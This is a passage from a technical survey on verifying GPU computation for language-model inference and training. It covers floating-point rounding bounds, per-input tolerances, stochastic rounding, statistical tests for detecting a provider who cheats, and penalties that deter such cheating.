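| MXFP4 and NVFP4 elements, E2M1 | 2^-2 | 25% | 1,024 |

The 4-bit formats can hold only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so each block of numbers shares a scaling factor. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 with a power-of-two scale. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 with an E4M3 scale, plus one fp32 scale for the whole tensor.

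The classical bound, nu/(1 − nu), holds only when nu is below 1, so it stops applying at 256 terms in bf16 and at 2,048 in fp16. A sum of 4,096 terms accumulated in bf16 has nu = 16. The actual errors can also be large. If a kernel adds 4,096 ones from left to right in bf16, the total stops at 256, because the next bf16 number is 258 and 257 rounds back down. A kernel that adds in pairs gets exactly 4,096, so the two results differ by a factor of 16 even though both kernels round every addition correctly.

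Other bounds exist at this length but are too loose to be useful. Shi's factor of nu·e^(nu) is finite for every n, but here it allows an error of about 140 million times the sum of the absolute terms. Even the probabilistic factor at λ = 4 allows an error of 1.9 times that sum.

### Summing in 32 bits and storing in 16

GPU kernels avoid this problem by adding in fp32 and rounding to bf16 only when they store the result. The product of two bf16 numbers has at most 16 significant digits, so it fits in fp32 exactly. For one multiply-add of this kind, Bhola and Duraisamy bound the relative change to the inputs by

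$$\bar u + u_{\text{store}} + \bar u\,u_{\text{store}},$$

where ū is the roundoff of the addition and u_store that of the stored format. With fp32 and bf16, the second term is 65,536 times the first. Over a sum of 4,096 terms, the accumulation can contribute up to 2.4 × 10^-4 of the sum of absolute terms, and the store still adds up to 3.9 × 10^-3 of the result.

Rounding the final result to a low-precision format removes most honest differences but magnifies the rest. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so two sums that differ only in the seventh decimal place are stored about 0.8% apart if they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

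Suppose two honest kernels each produce a million outputs between 1 and 2, and their fp32 sums always differ by 10^-6 before being rounded to bfloat16. A rounding boundary falls between the two sums about once in 7,800 outputs, so about 128 outputs differ by a whole step of 0.0078 and the rest match exactly. The step doubles at every power of two, so for a tensor with a range of values, the distribution of discrepancies has a large spike at zero and small ones at 0.0078, 0.0156, 0.031 and so on, with almost nothing in between.

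Percentile thresholds work badly on such a distribution. In this example every percentile up to the 99th is zero, so multiplying by a safety factor of 3 still gives a threshold of zero. If another honest input has more cancellation and 1.1% of its outputs differ, the 99th percentile rises to 0.0078 and the verifier rejects an honest run. The same safety factor raises the threshold on the maximum to three steps. A cheat could then move nearly 10,000 outputs by three steps each and still pass, while honest kernels move 128 by one step.

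It is better to measure the discrepancy by counting how many outputs differ and by how many steps, where a step is the gap between adjacent values in the low-precision format. When both sides start from the same inputs, the verifier can reject any output that is two or more steps away and limit how many are one step away. Outputs close to zero also need an absolute allowance, because bf16 steps shrink with the number and an ordinary fp32 error can then span many of them.

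The 4-bit block formats add another kind of jump. MXFP4 scales are powers of two, so if the largest entry in a block is near the point where the scale changes, one honest run may use a scale of 1 and another a scale of 2. An entry of 1.4 becomes 1.5 in the first run and 1 in the second, and other entries in the block can change too. A verifier that compares MXFP4 tensors should compare the scales first.

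A format's unit roundoff doesn't fully determine how much a model's answers vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared accuracy across three batch sizes and two GPU counts, with random sampling. Accuracy varied least in fp32 in most cases, but in 4 of 12 it varied less in fp16 than in fp32. Sampling noise probably explains some of these exceptions, so a verifier that compares final answers has to separate it from rounding error.

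### Calculating a tolerance for each input

Shi's tool, numoracle (October 2026), tests GPU kernels without a fixed tolerance. The tester writes the operator as a short program, usually under 30 lines, and adds the precision plan described earlier. The plan lists the formats of stored values and running sums, every quantiser with its scale, and the accuracy of functions such as the exponential.

The tool then runs this program in 64-bit arithmetic on the same input as the kernel. Alongside each value it keeps a bound on the error that a kernel following the plan could have made. An output o with exact value v passes the first check if

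$$|o - v| \le B, \qquad B = D + \min(W, \lambda R), \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{2\ln(8N/\delta)} .$$

D covers errors that the tool bounds without assuming they are random. W is the worst-case total of all the other errors, and R is their typical scale if they average zero. N is the number of outputs, and δ is the allowed chance of a false alarm per kernel call, which Shi sets at 10^-6. With 2 million outputs, λ is 7.8.

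The second check concerns the final store. If $v^-$ is the exact value before storing and $B^-$ bounds its error, the stored number must satisfy

$$\mathrm{fl}(v^- - B^-) \le o \le \mathrm{fl}(v^- + B^-).$$

Suppose the exact value is 1.905 and $B^-$ is 10^-5. The neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1.8984 and 1.9063, and every value within 10^-5 of 1.905 rounds to 1.9063. A kernel that truncates instead of rounding stores 1.8984, which is 0.0066 too low. A tolerance of one unit roundoff, 0.0074 here, would accept this error, but the second check rejects it. When $B^-$ is small compared with the step, the second check catches truncation in at least about a quarter of outputs. If the outputs are independent, the chance that 20 outputs from a truncating kernel all pass is at most about 0.3%.

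The bound must also account for rounding errors shared by many terms. Suppose a kernel rounds 1 + 3 × 2^-9 to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by the result and adds the products. The rounded number is off by 2^-9, so the sum is off by exactly 8. A model that treats the 4,096 errors as independent allows an error of only 1.42 and would reject this correct kernel. numoracle tracks the shared error and allows 17.1.

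### Why fixed tolerances fail on new inputs

RMSNorm, a simpler relative of layer normalisation, divides each row by its root mean square. Shi emulated correct bf16 versions of its backward pass that added terms in different orders, and looked for the smallest tolerance that accepted them all. Normally distributed inputs needed a tolerance of 0.00625. Rows whose mean square was close to zero needed 0.125, because dividing by a small number amplifies rounding errors. A verifier that allows 0.125 everywhere is therefore 20 times too lenient on normally distributed inputs.

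numoracle's 33,960 honest runs without a false alarm on each GPU, an RTX PRO 6000 and an A100, were 3,960 runs of correct kernels from three open-source libraries and 30,000 runs of harmless variants, such as kernels with other block sizes or reordered sums. These runs shared kernels and inputs, so they are weaker evidence than the 0.01% limit from the rule of three suggests.

Shi then changed the inputs. The tuned tolerances below had each raised at most 1% false alarms on every group of inputs used for tuning. The figures are the share of correct runs that each method rejected on the A100:

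| Method | Heavy-tailed values | Magnitudes from 10^-3 to 10^3 | Large common offset | Tiny values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| numoracle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned tolerances | 2.6% | 29.1% | 30.1% | 0.1% |
| The libraries' own tolerances | 20.1% | 25.6% | 39.4% | 0.2% |
| PyTorch's default tolerances | 34.9% | 31.5% | 36.3% | 17.6% |

numoracle's zeros come with a qualification. When Shi reran the doubtful cases with the final version, 634 of about 17,000 calls on each GPU came back as "inconclusive", because the calculated error range extended past the largest number fp16 can hold. A verifier needs a rule for such cases, and an inconclusive result can't count as evidence against the provider.

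Calibrating the tolerance on earlier honest runs did not solve the problem either. Shi tested Sarkar's rule, which sets the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of past errors, on new inputs. The rule rejected 31% to 41% of correct runs, depending on the library, and at least 90% where the rows were nearly degenerate. Sarkar's own test had rejected only 1.1%, but it reused the calibration runs.

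Although numoracle accepted honest runs widely, it still caught most faults. Shi planted small errors in the kernels, such as an extra rounding, a running sum in a shorter format, or a mask shifted by one place. Of the 124 errors that had any effect, numoracle missed 8, far fewer than the fixed tolerances did. Of 400 tuned configurations for one library, those with a false alarm rate of 1% or less on every input group caught at most 31 of 53 faults, while numoracle caught 50. Three of the eight faults it missed put a small stabilising constant in the wrong place. This changed the result on ordinary inputs by about one part in a million, far below a bf16 step, but numoracle caught every instance on nearly degenerate rows.

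The choice of reference can cause false alarms too. In one bf16 RMSNorm gradient, the kernel returned 0.00146484 and the 64-bit reference gave about 0.00146491, but PyTorch's bf16 version gave 0.0018158, which is 24% off. A test that treats PyTorch as correct rejects the more accurate kernel. Largely for this reason, PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of correct runs in one library and all 480 in another. A verifier could likewise reject an honest run if its replay is less accurate than the provider's run, so it should check a large bf16 discrepancy against a higher-precision replay before reporting tampering.

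False alarms also tempt people to loosen their tolerances. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries for changes to test tolerances and checked a sample by hand. After correcting for the search's errors, Shi found that developers had loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. In one library, a kernel read from the wrong memory position, but most of its tests used a tolerance of 0.5 and missed the bug. These developers weren't guarding against cheating, but a verifier under pressure from annoyed providers could also loosen its tolerances unless every change has to follow a new calibration.

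numoracle has practical limits. Checking all the outputs took a median of 83 times as long as running the kernel. That is affordable for the one operator at the end of a dispute, but not for a whole model. It also depends on assumptions about hardware that differ between chips. On both GPUs, the tensor cores' sums were biased towards zero, in a pattern that fitted truncation after every 16 products on the RTX PRO 6000 and every 8 on the A100. The probabilistic bounds for inner products assume errors that average zero, so they do not strictly apply to these kernels, and numoracle counts the whole accumulation error in D instead. Nobody has tested the tool against someone trying to evade it.

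### Rounding at random

Stochastic rounding chooses between the two neighbouring numbers at random. If x lies between the representable numbers a and b, with a below b,

$$\mathrm{SR}(x) = \begin{cases} b & \text{with probability } \dfrac{x-a}{b-a}, \\[2mm] a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the nearest representable values are 0 and 1, stochastic rounding turns 0.3 into 1 with probability 0.3 and into 0 with probability 0.7. The error is +0.7 or −0.3, and it averages 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

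*What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) uses π rounded to four digits as an example. Ordinary rounding always gives 3.142, which is too high by about 0.00041, so the sum of 10,000 copies is too high by about 4.1. Stochastic rounding gives 3.142 about 59% of the time and 3.141 otherwise, so the error in the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.05, ignoring any rounding in the additions.

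Connolly, Higham and Mary (2021) showed that stochastic rounding errors are mean independent. This is because the earlier roundings have already fixed the number to be rounded at each operation, and the new random draw makes the expected error zero whatever those roundings were. The √n bound from the martingale argument therefore holds by construction, and its probability is a frequency over repeated runs with new random numbers.

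The guarantee has limits:

- One stochastic rounding can be off by up to 2u instead of u, as *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* (2022) notes, because it sometimes picks the farther neighbour. A tolerance for a single operation has to double.
- A bias appears when a computation multiplies two values that share a rounding error, according to *Error Analysis of Sum-Product Algorithms under Stochastic Rounding* (2024). If 0.3 becomes 0 or 1 at random and the program then squares it, the average is 0.3 instead of 0.09.
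- Chips use a limited number of random bits, which makes the probabilities slightly wrong. El Arar and colleagues suggest about half of log2 n bits for a sum of n terms, or 6 bits for 4,096 terms, as the best balance between cost and accuracy.

Training recipes use stochastic rounding mainly for gradients. Many gradient entries are smaller than half a rounding step, so ordinary rounding always sets them to zero and the weights that depend on them stop updating. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) concludes that stochastic rounding appears important for nearly lossless 4-bit training. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained stably when only the gradients used it and diverged when the activations or weights did. A verifier should therefore expect stochastic rounding in the backward pass of some training runs, but rarely in inference.

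### How far apart two honest random runs are

If two honest runs round the same value with separate random numbers, and each rounds up with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 42% when p = 0.3. For values spread evenly between two neighbouring representable numbers, they disagree one time in three on average. By comparison, two deterministic runs in the bf16 example above disagreed on about one output in 7,800.

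Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness*, measured the resulting noise in a 12-layer language model trained with 8-bit integer matrix products. They compared its gradients with those from bf16 training and expressed the difference relative to the size of the bf16 gradient. The error in the gradient passed back through the layers grew from 11% at the top layer to 57% at the bottom, because each layer adds noise to what it receives. The error in the bottom layer's weight gradient was 46%.

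If two runs have independent errors of 46%, they differ by about √2 times that, or 65% of the gradient. The update-scaled tolerance of Fang and colleagues, applied to this layer's gradient with α = 0.1, would reject practically every honest step. With α = 1 it would accept them, but it would also accept tampering that changed the gradient by as much as the honest noise does. These figures are for small batches of eight sequences, and larger batches should average out more of the noise.

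The spread of honest results also depends on how the recipe uses its random numbers. Drawing a separate random number for each gradient entry is slow, so Wang and colleagues tried sharing one among all the entries for a token. The bottom-layer error rose from 57% to 88%, because the shared number pushes many entries in the same direction. Subtracting each group's average error reduced it to 48%. The precision plan should therefore specify the format, how random numbers are shared, and any correction.

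Little of this shows up in the final loss. With separate draws, the validation loss was 4.929 ± 0.019 (standard deviation over three random seeds), compared with 4.892 ± 0.015 in bf16. Wang and colleagues say three seeds can resolve differences of about 0.05 or more, so a verifier comparing final losses would miss tampering with a smaller effect.

### Sharing the random numbers

If both parties use the same random draw for the same entry, the spread between honest runs falls to roughly what it would be with ordinary rounding. The draw acts as a rounding boundary that both runs share, so values of 0.3000 and 0.3001 round differently only if the draw falls between them, which happens once in 10,000 draws.

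This is one reason the checkpoint has to include the state of the random number generator. *The Fourth State* (2025) points out that nobody can replay a stochastically rounded run without either that state or a record of every draw. The seed alone is not enough.

According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run designed for auditing, the random number generators on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same seed. Its solution is a counter-based generator, which calculates the draw for entry i directly from the seed and i. An ordinary generator produces draws in sequence, so entry 5 might get the fifth draw on one GPU but, if two GPUs share the work, the first draw of the second GPU's generator. With a counter-based generator, entry 5 always gets the same draw. The generator that Wang and colleagues used has this property, and it gave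 identical draws for every way of splitting the model that they tested.

Two programs can also apply the same draw differently. One common rule rounds up when the fractional part of the value is at least as large as the draw r. Another adds r to the value and discards the fraction. Both round up with the correct probability, but for a value of 0.3 and a draw of 0.2, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. With the same stream of random numbers, the two rules would disagree 60% of the time for the value 0.3 and half the time on average across fractional parts, which is more often than if the streams were unrelated.

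Chips also differ in how many random bits they use for rounding. To round fp32 numbers to FP8, AMD's MI300 uses 20 or 21 random bits and NVIDIA's Blackwell uses at most 16. Because of this mismatch, El Arar and colleagues say, matching results can't be assured even if software feeds both chips the same random numbers. Several patents avoid random number generators by taking random-looking bits from the data. This is reproducible when both parties hold identical data, but if their inputs already differ in the last digit, the random bits can differ too.

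If the verifier cannot reproduce the provider's random number generator, the provider could log its rounding directions, using one bit per gradient entry. For eight sequences of 2,048 tokens and a layer width of 4,096, that is 8.4 MB for each matrix at each step. If one random draw covers a whole token, the provider could instead log the draws, which takes about 14 KB at 7 bits each. This works only if both parties apply the draws by the same rule.

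### Low precision without a tolerance

The shortest formats can make matrix products easier to check than bf16 does. With 8-bit integers, the kernel adds the products as 32-bit integers, without rounding, so the total is the same in any order. A sum of 4,096 products is at most 4,096 × 127², or about 66 million, well below the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion. Honest runs can differ only in the scaling and rounding before and after the product.

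Similarly, fp32 can sum MXFP4 products exactly. Within one scale, every product of two elements is a multiple of 0.25 and at most 36, or 144 quarters. A sum of 4,096 products therefore stays below 590,000 quarters, and fp32 represents every whole number up to 2^24 (16.8 million) exactly. The sum is exact in any order, even if the scales of the products vary by a factor of up to 16.

*CertiSum* (2026) builds a training system on this idea. It certifies which MXFP4 sums are exact in any order of addition and uses exact kernels for the others. The training state matched bit for bit between AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and across several ways of splitting the model, and training was often faster than with bf16. A verifier could then reject a run over a single differing bit, even when re-running it on a different vendor's GPU.

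Exact products alone do not guarantee this. In the full training steps that Wang and colleagues timed, each chip added its 8-bit products exactly but rounded its partial sum to bf16 before the chips combined their results. Splitting the same layer across a different number of chips changes those roundings, even when every random draw is identical.

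## Turning a discrepancy into an accusation

A discrepancy beyond the tolerance shows that a run was unusual, but it does not prove that someone cheated. Before accusing anyone, the verifier needs to know how often honest runs exceed the tolerance, how many checks it made, and how common cheating is.

### The hypothesis test

Each check is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the provider followed the declared procedure, so its results differ from the verifier's only by honest noise. The alternative is that the provider did not follow it, for example by using another model, precision or temperature. The verifier reduces the discrepancies to one score, S, and raises an alarm if S is above a threshold.

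The false-positive rate is the chance that an honest run raises an alarm. If the verifier turns every alarm into an accusation, this is also the false accusation rate. Power is one minus the missed fraud rate for a particular kind of tampering.

The curve that plots power against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes is the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic). For the invented example in the first section, where honest and tampered runs lie three standard deviations apart on a logarithmic scale, some points on the curve are:

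| Tolerance | False-positive rate | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.4 × 10^-6 | 10% | 96% |
| 1.5 × 10^-5 | 1% | 75% |
| 3.5 × 10^-5 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 7.2 × 10^-5 | 0.01% | 24% |

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a random tampered run scores higher than a random honest one. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. But only the part of the curve with very few false positives matters for accusations. The AUC here is 0.98, yet the verifier would miss more than half of the tampered runs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

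### A thousand tolerances at once

Suppose the verifier sets each of 1,000 operators' thresholds at the largest discrepancy from 50 exchangeable honest runs, with no margin. As with TAO's thresholds, a new honest run has up to a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding each one, so it raises about 20 false alarms on average. Correlation between operators doesn't change this average, but it changes how the alarms are distributed across runs. If the operators are independent, most honest runs have between 11 and 28 alarms. If all the operators' errors rise and fall together, about 98% of honest runs have none and 2% have 1,000.

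The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-positive rate among the tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 1% across 1,000 operators means giving each a rate of 10^-5. The correction works however the operators are correlated, but meeting that rate by setting each tolerance at the largest discrepancy seen in honest runs takes 99,999 runs. Holm's refinement relaxes the limit for other operators only after one has failed, so it does not change whether an alarm occurs. Rounding theory can supply a tolerance that meets the 10^-5 rate without any runs, if its assumptions about bias hold.

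Another option is to multiply every tolerance by a margin, as Yao and colleagues do with their factor of 3. How much this helps depends on the tail of the distribution of honest discrepancies. If the chance of a discrepancy above x falls as 1/x², tripling the tolerances reduces the 20 expected alarms to about 2. If it falls as 1/x⁴, tripling reduces them to about 0.25, which could still mean an alarm on up to a quarter of honest runs. The false-positive rate for a given margin is therefore unknown until someone measures it.

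Pooling needs far fewer runs. The verifier divides each operator's discrepancy by that operator's usual scale, takes the largest ratio in the run, and sets a single threshold on that number. With 99 honest runs, and a separate set of runs to fix the scales, the false-positive rate for the whole run is at most 1%, however the operators' discrepancies are correlated. But the most erratic operator determines the threshold. If its discrepancy often reaches 6 times its usual scale in honest runs, a cheat can shift a quiet operator by 5 times that operator's own scale and pass. Averaging the ratios would be better at catching small shifts in many operators, but worse at catching a large shift in one.

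The verifier can use the pooled test to decide whether anything is wrong, then use the separate tolerances to locate the problem. When locating the problem, it can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives in a list of suspects. The procedure is a poor basis for the accusation itself, because if nobody tampered with anything, every entry on the list is a false positive.

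Using several detectors can also raise the false-alarm rate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several in parallel, each suited to a different fault, but six detectors with a 1% false-alarm rate each can together flag up to 6% of honest runs.

### How often an alarm is right

The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how many runs are tampered with. Let π be the share of tampered runs, β the power and α the false-positive rate. Then

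$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is tampered with, the false-positive rate is 1% and the power is 95%. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are tampered with and 95 of them raise an alarm. The other 99,900 are honest, but 999 of them raise an alarm too. Therefore, about 9% of alarms (95 out of 1,094) come from tampered runs.

A second replay helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. About 90 tampered runs and only about 10 honest ones would raise both alarms, so about 90% of the runs flagged twice would be tampered ones. Requiring both alarms lowers the share of tampered runs caught from 95% to 90%.

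However, two replays on the same type of GPU with the same library are not independent. If the provider's kernel adds numbers in a different order, both replays will differ from the provider's result in almost the same way. If this caused all the false alarms, the second replay would add no evidence. Even if it caused only a tenth of them, about 108 honest runs would raise both alarms instead of 10, and only 45% of the runs that raised both would involve tampering. A second replay on different hardware, ideally the provider's own type of GPU, gives much stronger evidence.

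### Deciding which variants count as honest

Karvonen and colleagues tested in November 2025 how the choice of honest runs affects detection. They used three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Their reference was vLLM, a widely used inference engine, running in bf16 on one H200 GPU at temperature 1. They compared it with four honest variants:

- four H200s instead of one
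- one A100
- four A100s
- one H200 with HuggingFace's library in place of vLLM

They also planted faults, each on a single H200: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache (the stored attention keys and values), a temperature of 1.1, a wrong random seed, and a sampling bug that picked at random from the top 2 or top 32 tokens 1% of the time. Each configuration answered the same 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per prompt, producing between 380,000 and 810,000 tokens.

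The verifier then did the following:

1. Run each finished text through the reference configuration and score every token, using the token margin or the projected activation distance.
2. Clip extreme scores at a high percentile of the honest scores.
3. Average the scores over random batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens.
4. Fit a classifier that separates honest batches from faulty ones on half of the tokens, and test it on the other half.

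For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the token margin detected 4-bit weights or a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens, and an 8-bit cache within about 1,000 to 5,000. Pooling all the honest variants made almost no difference for these two models. Detection from activations took far fewer tokens, about 1 to 4 for 4-bit weights.

Qwen3-30B-A3B was harder. The main results for this model pool the four honest vLLM configurations and leave out HuggingFace. Karvonen and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of 1%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5. The table converts it to the average share of faulty batches caught at false-positive rates between 0 and 1%, assuming the standard rescaling:

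| Planted fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong seed | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit KV cache | 8% | 44% | 86% | 100% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More tokens did not help with the temperature change. Its ordinary AUC rose to 0.77 at 10,000 tokens, yet the detector caught nothing at a false-positive rate of 1% or less. The score distributions suggest why:

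| Qwen3-30B-A3B run | Mean margin | 99.9th percentile of the margin | Tokens the verifier's filters exclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest: one H200 (reference) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Honest: four H200s | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.11% |
| Honest: four A100s | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.12% |
| Honest: one A100 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.11% |
| Honest: HuggingFace on one H200 | 0.06 | 5.24 | 0.24% |
| Fault: temperature 1.1 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.40% |
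| Fault: 8-bit KV cache | 0.02 | 1.80 | 0.40% |
| Fault: 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 3.07 | 1.14% |

The single A100 is much noisier than the other vLLM runs. Averaging over more tokens removes random noise, but it doesn't remove a steady difference between GPUs. The temperature batches probably scored higher than honest batches from three of the configurations and lower than those from the single A100, which would give an AUC of about 0.75. A quarter of the honest batches came from that A100, so any threshold with few false positives had to be above their scores, which would also put it above the scores of the temperature batches.

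Widening the honest pool therefore hid more faults:

| Honest pool for Qwen3-30B-A3B | Temperature 1.1 | 8-bit KV cache | 4-bit weights, wrong seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference only | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| All vLLM runs | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| All vLLM runs and HuggingFace | Missed | Hard to detect | Detected |

The pool of vLLM runs also hid the sampling bug that chose between the top two tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging, so that only rare large deviations counted, the detector separated the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They recommend watching several such averages, which brings back the multiplicity problem.

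Karvonen and colleagues left HuggingFace out of the main pool for this model because its margins were as large as those from an 8-bit cache, which they considered too large to treat as noise. They argue that the user has to decide which implementation differences are acceptable, and they separately report results that include HuggingFace. Excluding it is reasonable if the declared procedure names vLLM. But if a contract specifies only the model and bf16, a provider using HuggingFace has complied with it, and a verifier calibrated without HuggingFace would probably accuse that provider.

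The reason for the exclusion also applies to the single A100, which stayed in the pool even though its mean margin equals that of the 8-bit cache and its 99.9th percentile is more than twice as high. A verifier should decide which engines and GPUs count as honest before looking at the scores, because otherwise the false-positive rate describes only the providers the verifier chose to keep. A separate honest pool for each declared configuration would also help, since the detector caught even the smallest faults within a few thousand tokens when provider and verifier used the same setup.

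Mixing GPU types can also make a detector look better than it is. A wrong seed does not change the activations that a given text produces, so an activation check shouldn't detect it. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the activation detector separated wrong-seed runs from the honest pool with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.87. The planted faults all ran on one H200 while the pool mixed GPU types, so the classifier was probably detecting the difference in hardware. Karvonen and colleagues describe this artefact for other metrics and call it minor, and it almost vanished at false-positive rates below 1%. It still shows that detection results need a control in which nothing relevant has changed.

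### Counting independent cases

When a provider offers no shared seed, even honest runs produce different text, and the verifier has to compare meanings. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, studied a workflow that chains a language-model call, a document search and an outside tool. For the language-model step, Alimoğlu measured the cosine distance between the embeddings of two answers.

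Alimoğlu ran this step three times on each of 30 questions and split the questions into a calibration half and a test half. Each half had 45 pairs of answers to the same question, to represent honest replays, and 105 pairs of answers to different questions, to represent tampering. The best threshold on the calibration half was 0.608. On the test half, the same threshold rejected 104 of the 105 tampering pairs and accepted 44 of the 45 honest pairs, a false rejection rate of 2.2%.

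The 95% interval for the false rejection rate would run from 0.4% to 11.6% if the 45 pairs were independent, but the three pairs from each question share the same three answers. If we count questions instead, 1 of 15 had an error (6.7%, with an interval from 1.2% to 29.8%). Alimoğlu gives no interval for the 105 tampered pairs, because each answer appears in many of them. These pairs are also an easy test, because they use answers to different questions, which are much easier to spot than false answers to the right question. When a model wrote confident false answers to the right question, the threshold accepted 27 of 29, even with five replays each.

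The held-out half also exposed a mistake in a previous version of the study, which had reported perfect separation partly because it chose the threshold on the same pairs it scored. That version had also let the software inherit settings from the machine it ran on, and two honest answers to one question differed by 0.95. Fixing the prompt reduced the false rejection rate on held-out questions from 15.6% to 2.2%.

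Alimoğlu also tried setting the threshold separately for each check. The verifier replays the step k times, measures the distances between the replays, and accepts the provider's answer if its median distance to the replays is at most the mean of the distances between replays plus one standard deviation. This caught 19 of the 29 false answers, while the best fixed threshold that accepted all 15 honest runs caught 9. The per-check threshold accepted all 15 honest runs at k = 5 but rejected 3 of them at k = 3, because three distances give a poor estimate of the spread.

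For repeated checks, Alimoğlu suggests, but does not test, an e-process, which is a running measure of evidence that the verifier can inspect at any time. One version starts at 1 and, after each check, is multiplied by the probability of the result if the provider cheats, divided by its probability if the provider is honest. Suppose the check has 1% false positives and 95% power, and the suspected cheat tampers with 10% of runs. The check then raises an alarm with probability 10.4% for the cheat and 1% for an honest provider, so each alarm multiplies the evidence by 10.4 and each pass multiplies it by 0.905. For an honest provider the average factor is 1, so the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the checks continue. Three alarms in a row at the start would raise the evidence to 1,125, and the evidence against a typical cheat of this kind would reach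 1,000 after about 45 checks.

The guarantee requires a 1% false-positive rate for the provider being checked. An honest provider whose GPU is outside the calibration set might trigger an alarm on every check. The evidence would then pass 1,000 after three checks, and the accusation would be wrong.

### How large a penalty deters cheating

If accused providers lose a deposit, false accusations also affect the incentive to be honest. Yao and colleagues compare a provider's expected profit from honest work with the profit from running something cheaper, such as a smaller model. Let R be the payment, C the cost of honest work, C′ the cost of the cheap version and L the penalty. Let d be the probability that the verifier catches a cheating task, and ε the probability that it penalises an honest one. The expected profits are

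$$\text{honest: } R - C - \varepsilon L, \qquad \text{cheating: } R - C' - dL .$$

Honesty pays better if $(d-\varepsilon)L > C - C'$, which requires d to be larger than ε and

$$L > \frac{C-C'}{d-\varepsilon} .$$

The probability d is the audit rate multiplied by one minus the missed fraud rate. Suppose cheating saves 100 per task, the verifier audits 5% of tasks and an audit never misses fraud, so that d is 0.05:

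| False penalties per honest task (ε) | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Honest provider's expected loss per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2,041 | 2 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 25 |
| 4% | 10,000 | 400 |
| 5% or more | None | |

Once ε reaches d, no penalty works, because raising it hurts honest providers at least as much as it hurts cheats. Even at ε = 4%, the payment would have to cover an honest provider's expected loss of 400 per task, four times what cheating saves. The deposit must also be at least as large as the penalty, so the provider would have to lock up 10,000.

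The formula applies ε to every task, not only to audited ones. If only audited tasks can lead to a penalty, an error rate of 4% across all honest tasks means that 80% of audits of honest tasks go wrong. An error rate of 4% per audit is much less damaging. The honest provider's expected loss is then 0.05 × 0.04 × L, and the smallest penalty is 100/(0.05 × 0.96), or about 2,083, which makes the expected loss about 4 per task. A verifier needs to know which rate it measured before using the inequality.

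Yao and colleagues also let outsiders challenge a result in return for a share of the penalty. Their formula for a challenge against an honest provider includes the cost of the challenge and the lost deposit, but omits the reward the challenger receives if the challenge wrongly succeeds. With a penalty of 10,000, a half share for the challenger and a 4% error rate, this reward averages 200 per challenge. If a challenge costs 100, the challenger's deposit must exceed about 104, or challenging honest providers at random would be profitable.

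### Before accusing the provider

If two results differ, the difference does not show which one is wrong. The verifier should therefore replay the disputed step on another machine, preferably with the provider's type of GPU and software, and compare all the results:

| The new result is within tolerance of | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Only the provider's | The verifier's own machine or kernel was the odd one out |
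| Only the verifier's | Something went wrong in the provider's run, by accident or on purpose |
| Neither | The calibration set is too narrow, or the step is unstable on this input |

If the new machine uses the same kernels as the verifier's, their agreement is weak evidence. The same applies to the committees that Yao and colleagues use to settle disputes over a single operator. If five members each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest result, a majority will do so about once in 100,000 disputes. If all five use the same type of GPU, the rate could be close to 1%.

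A faulty chip can produce a large discrepancy without any dishonesty. Silent data corruption is a hardware error that returns a wrong number without any warning. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, describes a system that looks for it during the training of large language models, where several GPUs normally hold identical copies of the same part of the model. To test one layer, it does the following:

1. Send the same inputs and random-number state to every copy.
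2. Run the layer on each GPU with deterministic kernels.
3. Reduce each output to a 64-bit hash and compare the hashes.
4. If more than half agree, report the GPUs that differ. Otherwise, report the result as inconclusive.

With only two copies, the system can detect a disagreement but can't tell which GPU is at fault. It also can't detect a fault that all the copies share. In tests on a small model, it identified the right GPU for all 344 numerical errors that Wang injected through software, though this is weaker evidence than a test on real defects would be. Because some real defects appear only with particular inputs, the system tests GPUs during the training job, on the job's actual data, and can also scale the inputs up or down by a factor of ten.

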